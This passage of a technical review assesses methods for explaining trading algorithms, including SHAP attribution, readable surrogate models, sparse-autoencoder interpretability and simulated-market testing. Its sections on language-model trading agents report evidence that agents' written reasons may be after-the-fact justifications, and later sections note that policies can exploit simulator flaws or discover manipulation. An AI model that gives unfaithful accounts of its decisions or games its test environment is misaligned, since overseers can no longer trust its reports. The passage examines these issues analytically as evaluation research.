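The calculation also takes time. Three hundred features form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups, so the software tries only a sample of them. According to *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, a Risk.net commentary, most analyses now take minutes, and the most complex models take hours. Daniele Bianchi, a finance academic cited in the commentary, considers the techniques imperfect but says firms can combine several to approve models faster. A few minutes hardly matter when a firm is approving a model, but the retailer algorithm keeps buying while the analysis runs.

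### A portfolio study with untested explanations

Liu and Yang (2025) applied SHAP to a learned policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*. Their system sets monthly weights for the 200 largest American companies, buying some shares and betting against others. A neural network uses 94 characteristics of each company to compress the shares' returns into a few factors, and the policy chooses the weights from those factors. For each test year from 2000 to 2020, Liu and Yang retrained the system on the previous ten years of data. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.94 and a compound return of 24.6%. By the paper's formula, that return covers the whole test period, so it comes to about 1% a year.

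Liu and Yang explained the policy with DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Their main example is a chart of the software company Oracle in 2020. It covers a weaker version of the system, which earned 2.9% and used five published factors, such as the return of the whole market and the difference between small and large companies. In April, one of the best months for American shares since 1950, the policy gave Oracle a large positive weight, with the market factor contributing most. Oracle's shares rose, and Liu and Yang conclude that the policy acted "perfectly". In December the policy bet against Oracle, with the size and market factors contributing most, and lost money. They conclude that it was right about size and wrong about the market.

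Liu and Yang displayed these explanations but did not test them. They could have replaced April's market input with its average and run the policy again to see whether Oracle's weight fell. They could also have compared DeepSHAP with another method. Their account of each month depends on knowing how the month turned out, and it treats the market factor's contribution as if it were an investment in the market. A SHAP value measures only how much an input changed Oracle's weight, and a policy could also learn to sell Oracle after the market rises. The chart also averages each factor's contributions over all the past months the policy uses. If a factor's February data lowered Oracle's weight and its March data raised it by the same amount, the factor would appear to have had no influence.

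### Two inputs that always moved together

A correct attribution can also mislead, particularly when features are correlated. Suppose a is the order-book imbalance from an exchange's direct feed and b is the same imbalance from the slower consolidated feed. The two were equal in all the training data, and their average was zero, which serves as the baseline. The firm trains three models, with outputs 2a, a + b and 3a − b. As long as a equals b, all three give the same output, so their backtests, trades and profits are identical.

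At 10:40 both features stand at 1, and each model's output is 2. One way to attribute that output is to break the correlation, by combining the current value of one feature with the baseline value of the other. For the third model, a alone gives 3 × 1 − 0 = 3, b alone gives 3 × 0 − 1 = −1, and both together give 2. The Shapley values are

φₐ = ½ [ (3 − 0) + (2 − (−1)) ] = 3

φ_b = ½ [ (−1 − 0) + (2 − 3) ] = −1

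The other way is to respect the correlation. If a is 1, then b must also be 1, because the two have never differed. Knowing either feature is therefore enough to arrive at an output of 2, and learning the second adds nothing:

φₐ = φ_b = ½ [ (2 − 0) + (2 − 2) ] = 1

This result is the same for all three models because the calculation never uses a case where the features differ. Now suppose the feed for b fails and reads zero.

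| Model | Attribution to (a, b), breaking the correlation | Attribution to (a, b), respecting it | Output if b fails and reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| a + b | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3a − b | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 3 |

If the firm buys 100 shares for each unit of output, the first model keeps buying 200 shares, the second buys 100 and the third buys 300. If b instead froze at 1 while a fell to zero, the outputs would be 0, 1 and −1, and the third model would start selling. Someone who saw only the attributions of (1, 1) would have expected all three models to react to the fault in the same way.

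The attributions that break the correlation do predict the effect of the failure. Subtracting b's attribution from 2 gives the right output in every row. This works because the models are linear and the failed feed happens to read the baseline value.

The main objection to breaking the correlation is that it relies on impossible data, since the features were never at 1 and 0 together in training. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this method can test a model in regions where it had little or no training data. A linear model behaves the same way there as anywhere else, but a neural network's output could be almost anything. That is a good reason to respect the correlation in an ordinary market. But a broken feed produces these combinations, so when the firm suspects a fault, it needs to know what the model does with them.

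Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". In one of their tests, hypothetical loan applicants replaced their features with average values, following the order given by each kind of attribution. The model's estimate of their default risk fell much faster with the attributions that broke the correlation. In another test, 40 out of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the attributions that respected the correlation identified more of those 40. A trading firm should break the correlation to find out why a model bought, but may do better to respect it when researching which signals carry information about prices.

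### What an attribution can't predict

A value of +0.14 next to imbalance doesn't imply that more imbalance would have raised the forecast further, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves. A risk manager who sees the value will probably assume that it does. Suppose two models each have imbalance as their only feature. Both forecast 0.64 at the current imbalance and average 0.50 over the baseline. With one feature, the attribution is the difference between those two numbers, so it is +0.14 for both models. But one model's forecast could be rising with imbalance at that point while the other's is falling.

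Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus its baseline average. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends on its own function alone. SHAP meets both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. For any two kinds of behaviour near the current input, there are models that behave in those two ways and receive the same attribution. Any test that uses only the attribution to tell them apart therefore satisfies

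specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it reports no behaviour when it is absent, each measured on the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives one half for both, and no such test can improve on that trade-off.

The theorem applies to models as flexible as typical neural networks but not to linear ones. It concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still work well on a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five made up of tables on subjects such as wine and credit approval and three of images. They then used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed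 close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, which measure only how the output responds to small changes, sometimes did much better on the tables, but they also failed in many cases. The networks for the tables were small and none of the data came from trading, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about trading models.

They instead propose running the model many times with slightly different inputs. Suppose a firm wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs do. At 50 microseconds a run, that takes one second. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. By the paper's formula, one feature requires only five runs, but twenty would need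 about 200 million. The method therefore suits a risk manager who already suspects a few inputs.

### Older tests and the replies to them

Several earlier experiments tested the attribution methods themselves, mostly on images. In the best known, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. They reasoned that destroying what the network had learned should change the explanations. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as methods whose explanations did not depend on the weights. Both highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to its classification, but they were probably tracing shapes that would stand out whatever the network had learned.

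Later work narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified do respond when its weights are randomized. These include DeepLift SHAP, a close relative of the method Liu and Yang used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. The original findings are therefore weak evidence against SHAP. The test is still worth running on a trading model, because it takes little effort and a tool that fails it is useless for that model. Passing it shows only that the explanation depends in some way on the weights.

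Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms, and 21 of them had often met this problem. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders in several cases. Disagreement was greater on a dataset with twenty features and tended to grow with the complexity of the model, so it may be worse for trading models with hundreds of inputs. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

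A disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. In the example with two feeds, (3, −1) and (1, 1) are correct answers to different questions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would spare staff some confusion, but methods that agree can still share a mistaken assumption.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment most relevant to overfitting, described in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and photographs of dogs after planting a misleading clue in one category of images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The networks learned to rely on the clue. Researchers who already knew what to look for could use attribution to confirm that a network used the tag or the stripes. Attribution was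 less effective for the blur, and it could not reliably reveal a clue that nobody suspected. It also highlighted clues that a network wasn't using. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people recognise a defective model if they had not been told about the clues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some methods may be able to detect unknown clues, and proposed a way to compare them. But the problem is likely to be harder in trading, where a misleading pattern is less obvious than a hospital tag. For the model that learned from a price rescaled with that afternoon's data, SHAP would list the rescaled price as the most important input. A developer would expect a price to matter to a trading model and would see no reason to investigate.

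### From one action to a sequence

SHAP can explain the probability of an action in the same way as a forecast. The execution policy described earlier gave "buy immediately" a probability of 0.35. If its average probability of buying immediately is 0.15, SHAP divides the 0.20 difference among the features. This doesn't explain why the random draw then selected that action, or show whether the purchase was beneficial.

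Beechey and colleagues address the second problem by explaining behaviour and outcomes separately. In their example, a vehicle reaches a junction where a sign points right, and it turns right. Both roads lead to the destination and are equally long, so the sign gets credit for the turn but not for the result. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The expected reward is 9 if the vehicle follows the sign and 4 if it turns at random, so the sign's direction gets credit for the 5-point difference. In this calculation, v(S) is the policy's expected total future reward if it receives only the features in S at the current step and all features at later steps.

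A trading firm will find v(S) hard to calculate, because recorded prices don't show what would have followed other actions. It has to rely on a simulator, and if the simulator fills orders too generously, some features will get credit for future profits that don't exist. Many reinforcement-learning systems also train a second network to estimate future reward, and the firm can apply SHAP to that network instead. Beechey and colleagues treat this as a third kind of explanation, because it explains a predicted reward, and the prediction may be wrong.

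Their preferred calculation preserves the correlations between inputs, so it has the same drawback as before. In one version of the example, the vehicle follows the direction on the signs and ignores the distance, but the distance gets as much credit as the direction because either one is enough to identify the junction. The framework also allows for breaking the correlation, and a firm that suspects a fault should use that version. The published examples are small and don't involve trading. A follow-up, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), looks at how to approximate the values, since computing them exactly becomes impractical with many features.

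Explaining each action separately doesn't explain a run of trades. If the retailer algorithm makes 360 decisions in six minutes using 300 features, SHAP produces 108,000 numbers. Averaging them can hide a feature that first encouraged buying and later discouraged it. The algorithm's early actions also change its later inputs. Suppose a frozen bid causes the first few purchases, and the policy has learned to keep adding to an existing position. By 10:44, SHAP will attribute the buying mainly to the shares already held. This correctly explains the decision at 10:44 but leaves out the frozen bid that started the buying. The risk manager should therefore start with the first unusual action and work forward.

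### Using attribution to find a bad input

Attribution is most useful for deciding which inputs to check first. A simple measure is each feature's share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs:

share of feature j = |φⱼ| / ( |φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ| )

If the spread normally accounts for 4% of the total attribution and suddenly accounts for 60%, a software release may have started supplying it in cents when the model expects dollars. That would make the input a hundred times too large, and in a linear model its attribution would grow by roughly the same factor. Staff could find this within minutes without understanding anything else about the model. But a feed that freezes at an ordinary value may have an ordinary attribution, so this measure can't replace checking timestamps and input data.

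A fund can track the same measure continuously. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) monitors models by how their attributions are distributed, which doesn't require knowing whether the predictions were right. This is particularly useful when a fund may wait months for its results. A sudden change in the attributions may come from a change in the market rather than a fault, so it needs the same follow-up as any other alarm.

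Grouping related features makes the results easier to interpret. In the example with two feeds, a and b together get 2 for all three models, whether or not the calculation respects the correlation. A firm with ten versions of order-book imbalance can first measure how much imbalance mattered overall. To find a broken feed, it has to split the group again, and it should then use the calculation that breaks the correlation.

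The firm should confirm the attribution by changing the input it identifies and running the model again, as in the earlier test of the frozen bids. If the algorithm still buys, SHAP may have identified the wrong input, or another feature may contain the same stale price. The risk manager should then correct every feature calculated from that price feed and run the model once more.

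## Simpler copies, internal components and stated reasons

SHAP explains one decision at a time, and the retailer algorithm can make 360 decisions in six minutes. Other methods aim to explain the model's behaviour more generally. A firm can train a simple model to imitate the opaque one, examine the calculations inside a neural network or, for a language model, read the reasons it writes. During an incident, these explanations are useful only if they help the risk manager tell a fault from a sound strategy while the algorithm is still buying.

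### Training a readable copy

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that a firm trains to imitate an opaque one. When the opaque model is a reinforcement-learning policy, researchers call this process policy distillation. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) applied it to a trading model trained on order-book data.

The firm first lets the original policy trade and records each situation s, the action the policy chose and its estimate of what every possible action was worth. From these estimates it calculates the advantage of each action a:

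A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected future reward from following the policy both now and afterwards. An advantage of −10 cents means that, by the policy's own estimates, taking action a now would earn 10 cents less than following the policy.

The firm then chooses a form for the copy that people can read. Dispoto and colleagues used softmax regression, an extension of logistic regression to several actions. It calculates a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make the following score as high as possible, averaged over the recorded situations:

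Σ π′(a|s) A(s, a) − η Σ [ π′(a|s) − π(a|s) ]²

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the original chooses action a in situation s, π′(a|s) is the same probability for the copy, and both sums run over the actions. The first sum lowers the score when the copy favours actions that the original estimates will give poor results. The second lowers it for any difference between the two sets of probabilities, whether or not that difference leads to worse results, and η sets the weight of this second sum.

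The original model in the trading experiment used decision trees, one set for each action, rather than a neural network. At each step it could buy one unit, sell one unit short or do nothing. Its reward was the next price change multiplied by its position, and there were no trading costs. The copy's weights amounted to a rule of buying if the size at the best bid was larger than the size at the best ask, and selling short if it was smaller.

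The copy kept much of the profit. Dispoto and colleagues describe its performance over six runs with different random seeds as satisfactory compared with the original's, although they show the profits only in a chart. It is harder to measure what the copy lost. The original also used times, prices and other volumes, and a ranking of its inputs gave most of these considerable importance, but the one-line rule doesn't use them. They may have been mostly noise, or mattered in situations too rare to affect the average profit. The paper doesn't state how often the copy and the original chose the same action.

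This was also an easy case because trading was free. An action at one step had no effect on later rewards, so the model needed only the first round of training and was in effect forecasting the next price change. The experiment therefore leaves out the delayed rewards that make many trading policies hard to interpret. The rule is profitable only without trading costs, because it reverses its position whenever the larger side of the order book switches, and on a real exchange each reversal would usually cost at least the spread. It is more useful as a description of the original model than as a trading strategy.

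### Why 99% agreement can mislead

Firms often judge a simpler copy by how frequently it agrees with the original. Suppose the original makes 100 decisions. In 99 of them, the market is quiet, and the right choice gains 0.01 cents while the wrong one loses as much. In the other, the price is about to jump, and the right choice gains 5 cents while the wrong one loses as much.

| Model | Agreement with the original | Quiet moments | Price jump | Total |
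|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | +0.99 cents | +5 cents | +5.99 cents |
| Copy that is wrong only at the jump | 99% | +0.99 cents | −5 cents | −4.01 cents |
| Copy that is right only at the jump | 1% | −0.99 cents | +5 cents | +4.01 cents |

The copy with 99% agreement loses money, while the one with 1% agreement keeps two-thirds of the profit. This is why Dispoto and colleagues included the advantage in their score. The wrong action has an advantage of −0.02 cents in a quiet moment and −10 cents at the jump, so training gives the jump 500 times as much weight. Adding the advantage gave better and steadier results than plain imitation in a test on balancing a pole with 100 possible actions. Plain imitation was already good enough in another test, on driving a car out of a valley.

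The advantage can't give weight to a situation that the recordings don't contain. If the retailer algorithm makes one decision a second, it makes 23,400 in a trading day, and the six minutes after 10:40 account for 1.5% of them. A copy that differed from the original on every decision in those six minutes and matched it on all the others would still have 98.5% agreement for the day, or 99.97% over 60 days with one such episode. The advantage also comes from the original's own estimates, so if the original behaves oddly in a situation where it estimates that little is at stake, training will put little weight on reproducing the odd behaviour.

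A copy can match the original in every recorded situation and still react differently to a fault. In the earlier example with two data feeds, a copy with output 2a would match an original with output 3a − b until feed b failed. The copy would then buy 200 shares, while the original would buy 300.

Since the firm has the original, it can test the copy in situations that never occurred. It can construct cases with frozen bids, missing offers or unusually large positions, run both models on them and report how closely the copy matches the original in each kind of case. Some distillation methods already run the original repeatedly, usually in the situations that the copy's own actions lead to, so that small mistakes don't build up. Dispoto and colleagues avoid this because it requires continuous access to the original, but a firm investigating its own algorithm has that access.

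Suppose the firm had such a one-line rule for the retailer algorithm. If the bid size was larger throughout the six minutes, the risk manager would know that one-sided buying was normal for this model in that kind of market. This would be useful to know within a minute or two, although the model could still be wrong to buy. If the ask size was larger, the algorithm would have behaved differently from its copy. The cause might be a fault or a rare situation that the copy didn't capture, and the risk manager couldn't tell which.

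Running the copy on a separate data feed would help more. If the copy would sell while the original buys, the difference may come from a bad price in the original's feed. However, comparing the two feeds directly would reveal the same problem without a copy.

People also need to be able to use the copy under pressure. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) translates different kinds of copies into a common language and estimates how easily a person could work through each copy's decisions. The estimates don't require human participants, so they are only indirect evidence of what a risk manager could do in five minutes.

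### Looking inside the network

A neural network turns inputs into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. A single activation is often hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. This happens because networks store more patterns than they have activations.

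Researchers try to separate these patterns with a sparse autoencoder. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from h:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = Dh

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W, b and D to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + α Σ |hᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second encourages entries of zero, and α sets how strongly. Ideally, each nonzero entry represents one recognisable pattern. Researchers call these entries features, but "components" avoids confusion with the model's inputs. To find out what a component does, they can set it to zero or increase it, let the network finish its calculation and see how the output changes.

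In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), quantitative analysts at Barclays, applied these methods to language models on financial tasks. They used GPT-2, a small, older model, and Google's Gemma-2B. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence about a company with good earnings and checked which next word each layer favoured. The early layers favoured "fall" and the later ones favoured "rise".

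They also ran GPT-2 on pairs of sentences that differed in one key word, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which restored the right answer. The most influential activations were in layers 8 and 10 of the model's 12. Their example prompts test textbook knowledge, such as whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates go up.

In the experiments with Gemma, the researchers had the model describe the autoencoder's 16,384 components. It described component 471 as credit risk. The researchers increased this component while the model sorted statements about companies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The number of very positive statements it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral statements it mistook for somewhat positive fell from 132 to 36. The improvement is large, but the researchers don't report the effect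 of increasing an unrelated component, so it may not come from the component's connection to credit risk.

In the experiment closest to trading, Tatsat and Shater used news headlines and the accompanying price moves to train a decision tree. It predicted whether a price would rise or fall from the components that each headline activated. The tree associated financial terms with falling prices and ticker symbols with rising ones. Tatsat and Shater describe the important components as intuitive, but there is no obvious reason why a ticker symbol should predict a rise, and the pattern could easily be an accident of the data. They chose the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, but give no value for it in the text.

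These tasks are very different from explaining a live trading policy. The models completed sentences and classified text. They held no position, received no reward for trading and didn't affect prices. A diagram in the paper shows a model's output for Tesla changing from "buy" to "sell" after its activations are changed, but it illustrates the method and isn't one of the experiments. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that the methods are hard to apply to large models, that finance has no benchmark for checking such explanations, and that locating an important part of a network doesn't always show how an input such as volatility affected the decision.

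Tatsat and Shater believed their paper was the first of its kind in finance, but Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) had already used mechanistic interpretability for financial services in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*. *Beyond the black box*, the version of Tatsat and Shater's paper that Risk.net published in September 2026, presents the approach as a way to identify and locate modifications in a model's computations. A firm that suspects an unauthorised change can find it faster by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Mechanistic interpretability might later help to show what the change did.

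### Components of forecasting models

Models that forecast series of numbers are closer to trading models. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of Chronos, a general forecasting model with 710 million weights. He removed 392 components one at a time, and each removal made the forecasts worse. He concludes that the model uses all of them.

Part of his own data makes this doubtful. In the final layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input series, he removed 200 components one at a time. Each removal increased the forecast error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But when he removed all 200 together, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58. If each component were so important, removing all of them should have ruined the forecasts. Most of the increase in error from single removals probably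 came from replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, whichever component was missing. The evidence from the middle of the encoder is more convincing, because removing 64 components there raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32.

Mishra labelled the components by comparing them with artificial series that contained known patterns, such as trends, sudden jumps and changes in volatility. About 83% matched none of the patterns well enough to get a label. In the middle of the encoder, which mattered most for the forecasts, about three-quarters had no label, and most of the rest were related to sudden changes, noise or high volatility. If the same were true of a trading model, a risk manager who looked up the active components at 10:45 would find that most had no label.

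In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) try to make components of forecasting models more reliable. Their autoencoder discourages a component from switching on and off while the input hardly changes, and it separates patterns that several input series share from those specific to one. They also measure the effect of removing a component relative to the full reconstruction, which avoids the problem in Mishra's data. On three electricity-transformer datasets and one weather dataset, their autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations more accurately than four others.

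This didn't consistently make the components easier to interpret. On some datasets, Liu and Xie found trade-offs between reconstruction accuracy and how well a component tracked a measurable property, such as the series' slope or volatility. They argue that each claim about a component needs its own test. For example, a component may follow volatility closely even though removing it has no effect on the forecast. Calling it "the volatility component" would then be correct but wouldn't help explain the forecast.

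Even perfect labels could not have shown that the retailer's bid was frozen. The activations depend only on the inputs and the weights, so if a frozen bid of $100.00 produces the same inputs as a real bid that stays at $100.00, every activation will be the same. The same limit applies to readable copies and written reasons. To detect a false input, the firm has to compare it with something outside the model.

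Components could be more useful for faults that arose in training. Suppose one component becomes active whenever the algorithm's own purchases have just raised the price, and removing it stops the buying. That would be strong evidence that the policy had learned to respond to its own impact, which a replay can't reveal. But the firm would need to find and test such a component before the incident, and check its labels again after each retraining, because the same activations may have different effects with the new weights.

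### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that trades can give a reason for each trade in plain English. In *TradingAgents*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) present this as a major advantage over other learned models. In their system, language models take the roles of a trading firm's staff. Analysts write reports on a company's accounts, news coverage, social media and price charts. Two researchers then argue for and against buying, a trader decides, and risk managers and a fund manager review the decision.

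Xiao and colleagues argue that traders can understand and debug the system because every decision comes with detailed reasoning, and they include one day's full log as an example. They don't report testing whether the trades depended on the reasons in the log. Their backtest covered three months in early 2024, with returns of 23% to 27% on three shares. High returns over such a short period are weak evidence of skill, and they have no bearing on whether the written reasons are true.

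*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later project, gives more cause for doubt because of how its developers taught a language model to explain itself. They trained it to write an investment thesis that ends in one of five ratings, from strong buy to strong sell. They needed thousands of example theses, but the commercial models they wanted to learn from supplied only final answers, so they reconstructed reasoning that could have led to those answers. The developers thus produced theses to support ratings they had already assigned.

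Later stages of training rewarded the model for organising its thesis professionally, supporting its claims with quotations and sources, and giving ratings that agreed with what the market then did. The model could meet all three standards even if its rating came from something the thesis didn't mention, such as the recent price trend. It writes the thesis before the rating, so the text can influence the choice, but the training doesn't establish how much.

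*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the plans and reasons language-model agents write may not determine what they do, and may instead be plausible justifications after the fact. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) also describes the reliability of such reasoning as uncertain, and raises the question of whether better reasoning leads to better financial results at all.

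The choice of model also affects trades. *TrustTrade* (2026) found large differences in how language-model agents traded, and these persisted across information sources and system designs. The paper attributes much of the trading outcome to decision processes specific to each model. If one model buys and another sells on the same news, a reason that mentions only the news leaves out part of the cause.

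Counting what an agent's stated reasons mention is easier than testing whether they are true. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) uses a second language model to label whether each explanation refers to the agent's position, past prices or news. In the same paper, delaying the agents' trades reduced their performance, which suggests that the trades responded to current market information. Neither result shows that an agent bought because of the news it mentioned.

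To test that, the firm has to change the input. *TradeTrap* (2025) proposes a framework that interferes with an agent's inputs or tools and compares its reasoning, trades and portfolio value with those from an undisturbed run. A firm can do the same for a single trade. Suppose an agent writes that it bought because of an article about strong sales. Since language models usually produce different answers each time, the firm runs the agent 100 times with the article and 100 times without it. If the agent buys 90 times with the article and 88 times without it, the difference is well within the margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the article probably wasn't the main reason. If it buys only 30 times without the article, the result supports the stated reason. In the runs without the article, the firm should also remove other reports of the same sales figures, because any of them could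 lead the agent to buy.

A truthful reason can also accompany a bad decision. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents that make decisions on a client's behalf while another party tries to mislead them. It measured faithfulness by checking whether the available evidence supported each line of an agent's reasoning. In some failures the reasoning was faithful, so the faithfulness score alone didn't reveal them. In one case, an agent's only reason for its decision was a claim of scarcity that the other party had invented.

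An agent working from the retailer's frozen feed might similarly write that it was buying at $99.90 because it could sell at once for $100.00. That would be an accurate account of a faulty trade, and an experienced risk manager would recognise it as a sign of bad data. Written reasons can therefore help to find a fault when they mention specific numbers that somebody can check, unlike a reason such as "momentum remains favourable".

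For now, these findings matter mainly for slower strategies. *TradingAgents* makes 11 calls to language models and more than 20 to other tools for each prediction, so it could not have made the retailer algorithm's 360 decisions in six minutes. According to Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, a trade-press report, FMSB's February 2026 review of AI in trading excluded the direct use of generative AI as a topic that might deserve attention later. This suggests that large dealers didn't yet regard it as a pressing issue, though some firms may have been using it.

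### Getting to know a neural network

People who work with an opaque model every day may develop a different kind of understanding. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied a trading firm that was trying to explain the predictions its deep neural network traded on. They describe this effort as an interaction between people and the machine with both "anthropomorphic" and "technomorphic" elements, meaning that it drew on both human and machine characteristics. They compare the relationship to companionship between people and animals.

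The comparison is useful because people can know an animal well without understanding how its brain works. A dog's owner may notice that it is ill before a vet finds the cause. Staff who have watched a model for two years may recognise that its buying looks wrong before any alarm goes off, much as Man AHL's risk chief described getting to know learning algorithms. But they know the model's habits mainly from ordinary markets, and retraining may change those habits. Working closely with a model doesn't guarantee this kind of understanding either. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), an announcement of Borch's book of the same name, describes trading systems that are becoming opaque even to their designers.

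A firm can test whether familiarity, or any other kind of explanation, helps staff in an incident. It could take 40 recorded episodes of unusual trading that turned out to be sound, plant a fault in half of them, and rerun the algorithm in a simulator. The faults might include a frozen feed or a position that stops updating. Staff would then identify the faulty episodes. One group would see only the usual monitors, and another would also see the copy, the labelled components or the written reasons. Both groups should get only the few minutes they would have in a real incident, and nobody should tell them in advance which faults to look for. Someone who guesses will classify about 20 episodes correctly, with a standard deviation of about 3. However convincing the explanation looks, it has added nothing if both groups average 30.

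## Testing behaviour in simulated markets

A firm can experiment on a model without understanding it, by running a copy of the algorithm away from the exchange, changing the conditions and recording how the orders change. These experiments take hours or days to prepare, so a firm should run most of them before it releases a model. During an incident, staff can then look up how the algorithm behaved in similar conditions.

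### Experiments on a copy of the algorithm

The simplest experiment changes one input. The firm might rerun the retailer algorithm's decisions at 10:40 with positions of 0, 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 shares, leaving every other input as recorded. If the algorithm buys in all five cases, the size of its position isn't stopping it from buying. The firm can also remove each data feed in turn. Most owners would want an algorithm to trade less, or stop, when it loses a feed, and this experiment shows whether it does.

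The firm can test the algorithm in harder conditions by replaying a day of market stress. A replay of 6 May 2010, including the delays of more than 20 seconds in some public prices, shows which orders the algorithm would have sent first. The recorded prices don't respond to those orders, so to see what might happen next, the firm has to run the algorithm among simulated traders that react to it.

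Random choices can make a simulation's results hard to interpret. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, address this by copying a running simulated market, including its agents' histories and the random numbers it will use. They change one action in one copy and let both continue. Since the copies share their random numbers, any later difference should come from that change.

The researchers also compared unchanged copies. Language models they ran themselves gave matching answers 94–98% of the time, but models they reached through OpenAI's interface matched only 23–45% of the time. A firm should run this comparison first, or it may mistake ordinary randomness for a reaction to a change. It should also plant a few known faults to confirm that its tests can detect them.

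### What a simulator has to reproduce

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) uses a fairly typical simulated market with 1,010 background traders. Of these, 500 place orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and 500 buy or sell when the price departs from such an estimate. The other ten are fast traders that forecast the price from order-book imbalance. The simulator gives traders different delays in reaching the exchange.

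Researchers often check whether a simulator reproduces two properties of real returns: fat tails, meaning frequent extreme moves, and volatility clustering, meaning that large moves tend to follow large moves. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) reports a kurtosis of 11.54 for one simulated market (a bell curve scores zero) and a correlation of 0.081 between successive squared returns. In real markets, kurtosis ranges from about 1 to 100 and this correlation from about 0 to 0.2, so a simulator can pass the check and still be very different from the market the firm trades in.

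The check also doesn't measure how prices respond to the algorithm's own orders, which is what the firm most needs to know. In the earlier example of an algorithm reacting to its own trades, a chance rise of one cent grew to five. If a simulator gave the algorithm's orders a third of their real impact, the same rise would grow to only about 1.4 cents, and the algorithm would look safe. A trading firm can test for this by sending its own recorded orders into the simulator and comparing the average price moves after one second, ten seconds and a minute with those that followed the real orders.

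Other differences are harder to remove. Simulated traders usually follow fixed rules, whereas people eventually adapt if they keep losing money to the same trick. Simulated traders also tend to make their mistakes independently. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, warns that learning agents trained on similar data may share errors, and that a market design that works with random traders may fail with such agents. Simulating a thousand independent traders can't show what happens when several dealers' models withdraw their quotes at once.

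*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that hedge funds often train execution policies in simulated markets before using them live. Firms that do this should test the policy in a different simulator. If the training simulator fills orders more easily than a real market would, a policy that learned to exploit this error will pass every test run in that simulator.

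### An agent that learned to push up the price

Mizuta's experiment tested whether a program could discover market manipulation when its builder had given it no strategy. It used a genetic algorithm, which tests many candidates, keeps the best and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering them. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, and each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The candidates traded among 900 simulated traders whose orders depended on the share's fundamental value, its recent price trend and random noise. Profit was the only measure of success. With 10,000 candidates in each of 1,500 generations, the search took 15 million simulations.

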